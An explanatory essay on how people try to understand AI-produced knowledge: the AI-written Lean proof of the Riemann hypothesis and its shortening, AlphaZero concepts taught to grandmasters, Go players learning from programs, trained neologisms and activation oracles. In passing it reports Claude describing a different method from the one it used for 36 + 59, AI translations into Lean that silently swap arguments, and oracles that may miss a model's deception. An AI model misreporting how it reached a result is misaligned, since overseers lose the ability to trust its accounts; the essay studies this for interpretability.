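Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement would be false, since ζ(−2) = 0 and the real part of −2 is not ½. The clause about 1 is there because the zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib happens to assign a value of about −0.977 there. If it had assigned 0, the statement would have been trivially false without this clause. David Loeffler, who wrote the formal statement with Michael Stoll, first announced it without the clause, and two colleagues pointed out the problem. A mistake like that can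 get past any checker, because a checker only compares a proof with the statement it is given.

Anyone who reads those lines and trusts the checkers has very good reason to believe the hypothesis. But here people relied on software, whereas when they defer to experts about how an airliner works, some of those experts understand the relevant parts directly.

The proof is also a problem for the optimistic claim, which holds only if each conclusion involves only a few parts. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the main theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations, which are individual definitions and theorems. Lean generates some of these automatically, but even a small fraction of the total would be far more than a few.

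### Maps of the argument

People first tried to find out what was in the files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map, draws each file as a rectangle and shows which files rely on which others. The longest chain of dependencies has 203 links. An automatic classifier labels each file by area of mathematics, and its labels match a language model's reading of the file about half the time. These labels can easily be wrong, like those that researchers put on features inside a language model.

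*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is more ambitious. It divides the argument into 14 components and summarises it in three steps. They concern sums over the primes, of which the simplest is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y, summed over whole numbers n up to y

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise, and γ is about 0.577. The sum counts primes and their powers, giving more weight to the smaller ones, and the remaining terms subtract its expected trend. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) stays within about 0.046 × √y of log 2π, which is 1.838. For y = 10, G(y) is 1.861, which differs from log 2π by 0.023, within the limit of 0.146.

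The proof then runs roughly as follows:

1. Results from arithmetic put a ceiling on certain combinations of these sums. The combination stays below x^(½ + 9ε) at every point x between Y and Y^(3/2), where ε can be as small as one likes and Y can be arbitrarily large.
2. Suppose the zeta function had a zero with a real part above ½, say 0.6. It would make the sums swing by amounts that grow like x^0.6. With ε = 0.001 the ceiling grows only like x^0.509, so the swings would eventually break through it. There is therefore no such zero.
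3. Apart from the negative even numbers, zeros come in pairs that mirror each other across the line where the real part is ½. If there are none to the right of the line, there are none to the left.

Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well. The first is harder to understand. It combines several advanced theories with chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Within days, people could say how the proof ends and what its hardest step achieves, but they could not explain why that step works.

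The atlas does have one great advantage over most summaries. A computer has checked that its outline is a valid argument. Its makers stated in Lean that the first step implies the rest, with the first step as an explicit assumption, so the check does not prove the first step itself.

### Rubinstein's guide

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo tried to turn the code into a guide that number theorists could read. He posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages the day after that. He wrote the guide with three AI systems, Claude, Codex and Gemini, and it covers only the zeta function itself. It works out the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean code uses.

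The guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates and a main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the two estimates from theorems in the literature. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves none of them outright. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress, and one of its sections lists what remains to be written.

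This is real progress, even though the hardest mathematics is now in the thirteen hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a separate statement in classical terms, so specialists can divide them up, and a reader can see what the argument needs before knowing how to prove it. A large proof can be split this way because anyone who uses a theorem needs only its statement, however long its proof is. That makes a proof nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, and much easier to study than a network whose parts all add to the same running sum.

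### Making the proof 230 times shorter

The original files were never meant for readers. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge joked that a written version came to more than 250,000 pages, and later admitted it was about 60,000. Alpöge added that he would bet "most is unnecessary in the end".

A volunteer project called rh-trim tried to remove the unnecessary part, as described in the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the whole. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to the Mathlib library. Much of the length therefore had little to do with how hard the new ideas are. But when the volunteers looked for code that the final theorems never use, they found only about 8%, and the version without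 it never compiled.

On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a rewrite he had made with colleagues and Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, roughly 230 times fewer than the original. A second edition, which he intended to be readable, has about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six kernels, and all six accepted it.

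Sernau said little about his method. He expanded the definitions until he had one long, flat proof, simplified it, and divided the result into definitions and theorems again. This let him simplify across the boundaries between files. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, including one that removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, another problem in number theory.

This explains why the volunteers had so little success. They searched for parts that did nothing, but nearly every part did something in the existing proof. Most were unnecessary only in that a different proof could do without them. Similarly, experiments that remove parts of a neural network can show that the model relies on a part, but not whether a much simpler mechanism could do the same job.

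The 17 million lines were therefore a very poor guide to how complicated the proof has to be, and even 76,000 may be more than it needs. Jay quotes someone who was working on a shorter version with a rival AI model and had completed about 70% of it in 35,000 lines. At that rate, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines.

A shorter proof is not necessarily easier to understand. Sernau's edition for human readers is four times as long as the compact one. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's training program is short, but people cannot understand the system's moves by reading it.

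It is unclear how much more readable the proof is in practice. Jay reports, from the project's notes, that Claude wrote all the code and documentation while people gave direction and advice. As of 26 November, no mathematician had read the proof through and no paper accompanied it. Artificial Wasteland quotes the notes' instructions for readers who want to trust the result, which are to read the statements and the list of axioms, then build the files or replay them through a checker. Someone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true would have to read much more.

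Jay estimated that the compact edition would correspond to a paper of under 1,300 pages, but that estimate relied on Alpöge's joke figure. The corrected figure would give about 310 pages. Both estimates are rough because they assume that a line of the compact edition contains no more mathematics than a line of the original. Still, specialists do read difficult mathematics papers of around 310 pages.

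### How digested a proof is

Alpöge's proof was one of three AI-assisted results announced on the same day. The mathematician Terence Tao, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), listed them in order of how "digested" they were:

| Result | What people had to read | How far people understood it |
|---|---|---|
| The Euler equations for an ideal fluid can break down in finite time | A human-readable proof, with a Lean version | Most digested of the three |
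| The Navier–Stokes equations for a viscous fluid can too | A paper that is "technically human-readable", with a Lean version | The strategy is broadly clear, but someone still has to write a proper proof |
| The generalized Riemann hypothesis | Lean only | A first impression of which theories it uses |

All three results came with a formal proof, so their order doesn't reflect how certain they are. The second paper uses a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao describes this as one of the ways experts had expected the problem to be solved. A mathematician who already knew that plan could make sense of the paper quickly, even if it was badly written. Nobody had a similar plan for the Riemann hypothesis.

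Tao expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but thought having a human author to talk to would help. Alpöge can explain the ideas he started from, but he has said that Claude far outpaced him towards the end and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics it used there. His colleagues may have to learn those parts from the code or from Claude, as he does.

AI systems can also produce results that are easy to understand. One paper with Claude as its named author proves that at least two thirds of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the line and are simple, meaning that each counts only once. It too has a Lean proof, but a specialist can learn the main idea from the abstract. A 1973 argument needed to assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the paper replaces that assumption with an inequality about matrices.

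A readable proof can still be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, several people reported problems within about eight hours, having found them with the help of AI models.

A proof that people have not yet understood may also harm future mathematics. In September, Tao (2026) had warned that an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could contaminate the problem "as a source of further advances". Engineers already know how to simulate fluids well, so he saw little direct practical use in the answer. If such a problem is valuable mainly for what people learn by solving it, a correct answer that teaches them nothing takes away most of its value. People and AI systems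 kept working on the Riemann proof after the question was settled, and they shortened it, which is some reason to be less worried.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. At about 13 million lines of Lean, the proof is nearly as long as the original Riemann proof. But mathematicians had already understood this theorem's proof for three decades.

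Andrew Wiles published his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, in a 129-page paper. A reviewer's question had exposed a serious gap in an earlier version, which took him a year to repair. Other mathematicians later wrote simplified accounts, and the Claude agents followed one of these. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* outlines the argument. A solution to Fermat's equation would give a certain curve with strange properties. Wiles's method shows that this curve must be "modular", which ties it to a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then implies that another such function, of an especially simple type, would have to exist. No functions of that type exist, so there is no solution.

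That outline is about as short as the one for the Riemann hypothesis, but some people can expand any sentence of it in as much detail as a questioner wants. Nobody could yet do that for the first step of the Riemann proof. Whether people can expand any part on request seems a better measure of whether they understand something large than its length or how much of it one person has read.

The code is long mostly because of how formal proofs work. Anthropic explains that a written proof skips obvious steps and relies on centuries of published work, while a Lean proof must include every step and can build only on the small part of mathematics that people have already formalized. About 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate, and Mathlib would not accept the code in its current form. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an exposition that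 people can understand.

### When the written proof and the checked proof differ

If AI systems write both the formal proof and the exposition, people need to know that the two match. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, October 2026), which Torres summarises, argues that when an AI system translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may provide no information about the written argument. For example, it shows that the Lean proof published with a Navier–Stokes result that OpenAI announced earlier in 2026 does not correspond to the written proof.

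Suppose a written proof gives a faulty reason for a true statement. When a system translates the proof into Lean, Lean's kernel rejects that reason, so the system searches for another and finds one the kernel accepts. Both proofs end with the same correct theorem, but a person who studies the written one learns an argument that doesn't work.

Claude did something similar when it added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. In both cases, the written account misdescribes how the result was established, and the problem is hard to notice because the answer is correct. The problem is less serious in mathematics, because the Lean code remains available and anyone can compare the written account with it, though few people would do so for 17 million lines.

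A mismatch need not involve an error. During the work on Fermat's Last Theorem, a human reviewer's remark prompted Claude to reread the statements of one finished part and work out which of Barry Mazur's arguments that part followed. Claude concluded that the code used his 1977 argument, not the 1978 one that Claude thought people usually cite at this point. Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematics in Claude's notes, but if Claude was right, a mathematician who assumed the code used the 1978 argument would have misunderstood that part, even though the proof was valid.

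As Torres points out, the Riemann proof did not have this problem at first because it had no written version. It now has several guides, and AI systems wrote or helped to write at least some of them. Lean does not check the comments in its files, so the documentation in Sernau's readable edition is no more guaranteed to be correct than any other text by Claude.

A computer can check parts of a guide. An author can write each main claim as a Lean statement, then have the computer confirm that the existing code proves each one and that together they imply the theorem. The atlas already does some of this. These checks guarantee that an explanation's main steps are correct, but they don't cover remarks such as "this is the key idea" or "this works because the two sums nearly cancel", which no checker can confirm and which readers often need most.

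### What a proof leaves out

This gives some encouragement to people who want to understand a capable system. A proof that seemed hopelessly large in the week of its release was far smaller a few days later, and people had a rough map, a partial guide and a list of what was missing. But they needed enormous help from AI, and so far they understand only the outline. After a few weeks, it is too early to tell how much of the rest they will understand, since experts needed months to verify the 129 pages of Wiles's proof.

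A proof is an easier case than a robot's knowledge of kitchens, partly because it does not change while people study it. Sernau's rewriting shows what happens when a proof does change. The atlas links each step to particular lines of the original code, so where the new version uses a different argument, the links lead to the old one. The five theorems and the proof's overall purpose stayed the same, but the explanations of its details need checking again. If a robot learned every day, explanations of what it knows would need the same checking every day.

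Mathematics also has an exact standard of success. About twenty lines are enough to state what the proof had to achieve, and software can confirm that it did. Nobody can specify knowledge of kitchens so briefly and exactly. If someone replaced the robot's network with one 230 times smaller, they could test the new network on many cups, but no checker could certify that it contained all the knowledge in the old one.

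The largest difference is that the proof is something Claude produced, while Claude's knowledge is in its weights. Alpöge credits Claude with proposing to use chains of about √x theta lifts, a number he expected to astonish other mathematicians. The Lean code shows that the proposal works, but it does not record why Claude thought of the idea, which parts of the model combined to suggest it, or what else the model could do with what it knows. A mathematician who understood every line would know why the Riemann hypothesis is true and might learn new methods, but would still not know how Claude found the proof.

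## Putting what a model has learned into human terms

Mathematicians can study Claude's proof because Claude wrote it down, but most of what a model has learned exists only as weights and activations. People can't use that knowledge until someone translates it into terms they understand. Researchers have tried to do this by teaching people from examples, coining words for a model's concepts, and training AI systems to explain other AI systems.

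How much needs translating depends on how far a model's concepts overlap with people's. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* detected many human chess concepts in the network of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and had never seen a human game. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers detected human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play. Either the deeper layers work with something other than the usual chess concepts, or they store those concepts in a form that the detection method misses.

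### Finding ideas that only the machine has

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people lack and then tried to teach them to people. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring a tree of possible moves and replies, with a neural network to evaluate the positions. The researchers assumed that an idea behind a plan would appear as a direction in the network's activations. They looked for such directions as follows:

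1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. The stronger version was 75 rating points ahead, which means it should score about 61% against the weaker one.
2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero chose and several lines that it rated lower.
3. They searched for a direction v along which the chosen line scores higher than the others:

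   minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the list for a worse line. If these are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the direction (1, 0) qualifies because it gives 3 for the chosen line and 1 for the other, while (0, 1) fails because it gives 1 and 2. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Keeping it small leaves most of them at zero, so the concept involves few neurons. As written, the formula would also accept a direction made entirely of zeros, so the chosen line has to score strictly higher at some point. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

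The researchers searched two late layers of the network. In both, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than positions from grandmasters' games, with 8,269 against 7,857 in one layer and 6,771 against 6,544 in the other. This was a hint that, in these layers, AlphaZero's games contained something that the grandmasters' games did not.

The search produced many directions that were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them twice. The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. The student was an early saved version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to copy the final version's moves on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student learned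 much more from positions that shared a concept. After 50 passes through a small set of them, it played such positions as well as AlphaZero did after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the directions.

The second filter removed concepts that human play already contains. The researchers built one set of basic directions from human games and another from AlphaZero's games, and tried to reconstruct each concept from each set:

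novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

If the error is 0.5 with the human set and 0.3 with AlphaZero's, the novelty score is 0.2. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every number of basic directions they allowed. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. From 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

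The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with human games, not its knowledge with human knowledge. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely get to play it, or avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then recruited four leading grandmasters, each of whom had held a world championship title. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, which nobody named or described to them. They solved puzzles that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred play in the same puzzles, and then solved new ones.

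| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Eight rises and two falls that add up to a net gain of 11 puzzles must give a standard error of at least 0.3, so the result is less certain than it seems.

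Even a reliable gain could have several causes. The later puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. The first round may also have made the players more willing to consider strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who look for hidden ideas every day, but they accept that it could explain part of the gain. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to settle this, but the study included such a comparison only for the student network. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

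In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero puts the bishop on g5 first, lets Black drive it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so the extra bishop move isn't wasted. A few moves later White can give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn hadn't advanced. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

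Schut and colleagues admit that this puzzle has no obvious link to another one for the same concept. They roughly describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but warn that this may miss much of the idea. So the players may have learned to use something AlphaZero knows that neither they nor the researchers could put into words. That is only partial success by the tests of understanding that Barrett and colleagues propose, which include explaining a subject and challenging it. The method also looks for one concept per plan, although a plan may rely on several, so it does not explain how AlphaZero combines them.

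### What happened to Go players

Go offers evidence on a far larger scale. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They judged each move with KataGo, a program that is much stronger than any person:

quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

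If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97%. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared the following year.

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes two other studies of this change. One found that quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release, and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones. The other compared professionals who had access to such a program with players in the Korean Army, who did not. The army players showed no significant improvement, which is good evidence that the programs caused the gain.

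Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before in their records. After 2016, these novel moves began to come earlier in the game and got better. Before then, a novel move was on average 0.61 points worse than a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Familiar moves then improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, which narrowed the gap to about 0.1 points.

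Players could have achieved this by memorising the program's moves, so the researchers tested that explanation in several ways:

- They excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, so players could hardly have memorised a reply, yet moves 21 to 50 had improved too.
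- They looked at moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help. These had also improved.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests rule out copying whole sequences as the full explanation. They are weaker evidence against memorising moves for part of the board. Go players learn standard exchanges for a single corner, and a player could take one from a program and use it in a game whose full sequence of moves is new.

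The opening moves changed much less. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) studied 118,348 games played between people from 1600 to 2024, looking mainly at the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted abruptly in 2018, but the rate of change soon returned to its level before AlphaGo. No new families of openings appeared, whereas players in the early 20th century had invented many. The two studies are compatible if players kept the established openings and found better ways to continue from them.

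Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by replaying the moves that programs suggest, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice over 37% of the time. That figure alone does not show that he copies AI, because about 40% of the moves in game records studied by the researchers Shin and colleagues matched KataGo's, and most of those records predate KataGo. The two counts may cover different stages of the game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* provides better evidence that people learn from machines, reporting that agreement between people and a program of this type has risen steeply since 2017.

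Players have improved by learning from AI without fully understanding it. The forum user towforce (2026), in *Article*, quotes an *MIT Technology Review* report that even top players do not understand all of AI's moves. One told the magazine that "it seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension". Lee Sedol, who has since retired, said that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art".

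Players made these gains by proposing moves, seeing how the program rated them and adjusting, without needing to look inside the program. This works well in Go because a program can evaluate any move immediately and a game has a clear winner. Someone could ask the kitchen robot to rate a thousand arrangements of cups, but would have no comparable way to confirm that its ratings were good.

### New words for a machine's concepts

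The grandmasters had no name for what they were learning. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need such names to discuss a machine's concepts at all. Their main example is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play it, and people still have no general account of the idea behind it.

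Using an old word for a machine's concept can also mislead. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". The name encourages people to assume the neuron responds to what they mean by sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", would remind them that they still have to find out where the machine's concept differs from theirs.

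A useful word also has the right amount of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, and a word like "thing" is too vague. The paper compares a full account of a network's circuits to the overly specific word, and a test of its outputs alone to the vague one.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description in ordinary language may always be possible, but they argue that it would be clumsier than a new word and harder to build on. Someone without the word "house" could describe a house each time, but could not form "houseboat". They also expect models' concepts to become less like people's once models surpass people, although critics could argue that the concepts will grow closer as models improve. Their reason is that a superhuman system must be able to do something that people cannot yet do.

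To train a new word, researchers do the following:

1. They add a token to the model's vocabulary. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding, so the new token gets one too.
2. They write prompts that use the word, such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each prompt with one response that shows the concept and another that does not.
3. They adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, until the model favours the responses that show the concept.

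They choose the embedding E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y_c, y_r), where x is the prompt, y_c is the response with the concept, and y_r is the one without it. The loss L falls as the model comes to prefer y_c. They leave the other weights unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

The paper tries this with three words in Google's Gemma models. Two of them convey a human concept to the model. One made the model much better at writing responses of a requested length, which it never managed in the test without the word. The other made its responses more varied. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9 without this word, the model nearly always answered 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. Random guessing passes 99% after 40 guesses. The new word greatly improved the model's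 chances.

Only the third word carries a concept from the model to people. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word, "good-M", on the best and worst of them. The model wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely good-M" tiramisu recipe and refused when asked for an "extremely not good-M" one, although no training example had used the word with "not". Refusals were often the responses that Gemma scored lowest, so the word revealed something about its standards. But the average scores differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, and people could have learned about the refusals by reading the low-scoring responses.

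### Asking a model what its new word means

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small Gemma model seven new words using example responses but no definitions, then asked it what the words meant. When asked about a word that made it give wrong answers, the model replied that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

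A model can easily invent a definition, so the researchers tested each one by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. They call this plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the word's intended effect that the definition reproduces:

score = (result with the definition − normal result) / (result in the training examples − normal result)

For example, the model normally wrote 42.9 sentences per response, and the training examples for a "single-sentence" word averaged 1.2. A definition that brought the model down to 22 sentences would score (22 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or about 50%.

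| What the word asks for | New word | Longer description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long response | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| A single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| A wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven words | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The longer descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves on average. This is encouraging, but a high score doesn't mean a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127% because it produced worse answers than the training examples had. Its instructions were to give random words, misspellings and refusals, which goes well beyond being wrong. Also, a stronger model, Gemini, wrote the descriptions by summarising Gemma's replies to a list of questions. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini simply based its description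 for "like" on how often Gemma used the word in those replies.

Some definitions worked on models but made no sense to people. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of an early "single-sentence" word, it gave "lack". They then asked it to "give me a lack answer", and its responses shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. Both models responded to "lack" as if it meant something like "brief".

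In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose the concept, so they already knew what a correct definition would look like. The closest they came to a machine's own concept was a word for responses to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt contained this word, and 28% of the time when it contained examples instead. The word gives people control over the concept, but they still have to work out why Gemini assigns those responses a higher probability.

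Later work has mostly used new words to communicate concepts to models. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a word from written definitions alone and uses it, for instance, to steer a model away from making things up. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word for an unwanted trait, uses it as an instruction during further training, and removes it before people use the model.

### Models that read activations

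Training a word takes many examples of a concept that someone has already noticed. A sparse autoencoder can find directions that nobody was looking for, but people have to label them. It would be simpler to show a model's activations to another model and ask what they mean. *Activation Oracles* (2025) introduces models that answer questions of any kind about activations in ordinary language. It builds on earlier decoders that each answered one kind of question, such as what a model believes about its user.

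An activation oracle works roughly like this:

1. Researchers run the model they want to study on a text and record its activations, one list for each token.
2. They insert these lists into the oracle's input, in places reserved for them, and add a question.
3. During training, they compare the oracle's answer with one they know to be right and adjust its weights.
4. Afterwards, they use it on new activations and new questions.

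In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a copy of the studied model with a small set of extra trained weights, and it reads a single layer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses one that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion weights. It saw 64 examples in each of 4,500 training steps, or 288,000 in all:

| Share of training examples | What the oracle had to do |
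|---|---|
| 37.5% | Answer questions about the user |
| 37.5% | Predict the context of a passage of web text |
| 20% | Predict the model's response |
| 5% | Predict the next step of the model's chain of thought |

All these tasks have answers that people can check, because they concern the user, the text or the output. Nobody has a supply of correct answers about how a model combines its parts, so researchers can't train an oracle on them directly. To explain why a model chose its answer, an oracle has to go beyond what it was trained to do.

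The results so far call for caution. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that one team tested publicly released oracles on safety tasks that year and found about half of their free-text answers too generic to check. An answer such as "the model is considering how to respond" can hardly be wrong. The team blamed three causes, all of which it thought developers could fix. One was that nobody had trained the oracles to express how sure they were.

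Other researchers have reduced false answers by asking an oracle the same question several times and keeping only an answer that comes up often enough. If eight of ten answers are "Texas", they keep it, and if the answers vary widely, they discard them all. This removes inconsistent guesses but not a mistake the oracle makes every time. An oracle's stated confidence may not help either. The same paper cites a finding that a language model's stated confidence barely predicted whether its answer was right, although a simple classifier could predict this from the model's activations.

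*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* concerns another failure, in which a fine-tuned oracle cannot put particular concepts into words even when they are present in the activations. If an oracle reports no sign of deception, there may be none, or the oracle may be unable to read it.

An oracle can also be right for the wrong reason. Suppose it reads activations from the Dallas prompt and reports that they represent Texas. It may have detected the model's Texas features, but because it is also a language model, it may have detected only "Dallas" and inferred the state itself. An experimenter could check by swapping the Texas features for California ones, as Lindsey and colleagues did. A reliable oracle should then report California.

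### Agents that run experiments, and models that teach

An oracle examines the activations once and answers, but AI systems can also form a hypothesis and test it, as a researcher would. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations of about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word of other texts. The researchers scored the explanations by how well these predictions matched the real responses, and only a little over 1,000 scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match.

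Interpretability agents also run experiments. MAIA, an agent that MIT researchers presented in 2024, studies the parts of networks that process images. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs on grass, MAIA can generate pictures of a dog indoors and of grass without a dog, measure the neuron's response to each, and revise its hypothesis, repeating the process as needed. The researchers found that it still required human supervision because it sometimes looked for evidence that confirmed its first hypothesis or drew conclusions from too few experiments.

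These agents could do much of the work that now limits circuit research, such as reading attribution graphs, each of which takes a trained person an hour or two. But someone still has to read what the agents find. If an agent wrote one correct sentence about each of the 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, the text would be about as long as several thousand books.

Been Kim and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a model should teach people what it has learned, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The person and the model hold a long conversation, in which the model keeps track of what the person already understands and chooses its next explanation accordingly. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar for chess, where grandmasters would try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies, instead of only studying its preferred lines. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann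 proof, which he wrote with three AI systems, shows that people already work this way.

Kim and colleagues accept that a conversation may cover less than a systematic inspection would, and that it is poorly suited to high-stakes cases if the model might be deceptive. A conversation is also hard to evaluate. Two people will ask different questions and get different explanations, and either may be satisfied with a false one, as most people would have been with the model's account of how it adds 36 and 59.

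### Who explains the explainer

Cheng objects that a model which explains another model needs explaining itself. The objection applies to oracles, agents and teachers, and it seems to lead to an endless chain of explainers.

People can avoid the chain by testing the explanation instead of the explainer. Suppose an oracle's explanation is that the kitchen robot moved a glass because it was near the edge and breakable. If so, the robot should not move a steel cup from the same spot, and it should not move the glass if an experimenter suppresses the feature for "breakable". Plug-in evaluation and OpenAI's scores for neurons rely on the same principle.

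This reply works only for explanations that predict something definite, which excludes about half of the answers in the 2026 test of oracles. It also covers only the kinds of input that somebody tries. If an explanation correctly predicts the robot's behaviour in 300 randomly chosen cases, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 1% of similar cases. But if the robot has a dangerous fault that shows up once in a million cases, 300 random tests have only a 0.03% chance of revealing it.

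When GPT-4 predicts a neuron's responses from an explanation, a high score shows that GPT-4 can use that explanation, but people might not be able to. For example, "lack" would do fairly well as an explanation of brevity if explanations were tested only on machines. Researchers have to test an explanation on people to find out whether it helps them.

That becomes harder as the number of explanations grows, so researchers increasingly let models do the judging. In the experiments with new words, Gemini wrote the longer descriptions and also scored the flattery, the refusals and the wrong answers. Models that learned from similar data may share blind spots and so approve each other's mistakes. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* that confirming whether an AI system is reliable requires a check that "does not rest wholly on the systems being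 checked". People could check a random sample of the models' verdicts, though this only works for verdicts that people can judge.

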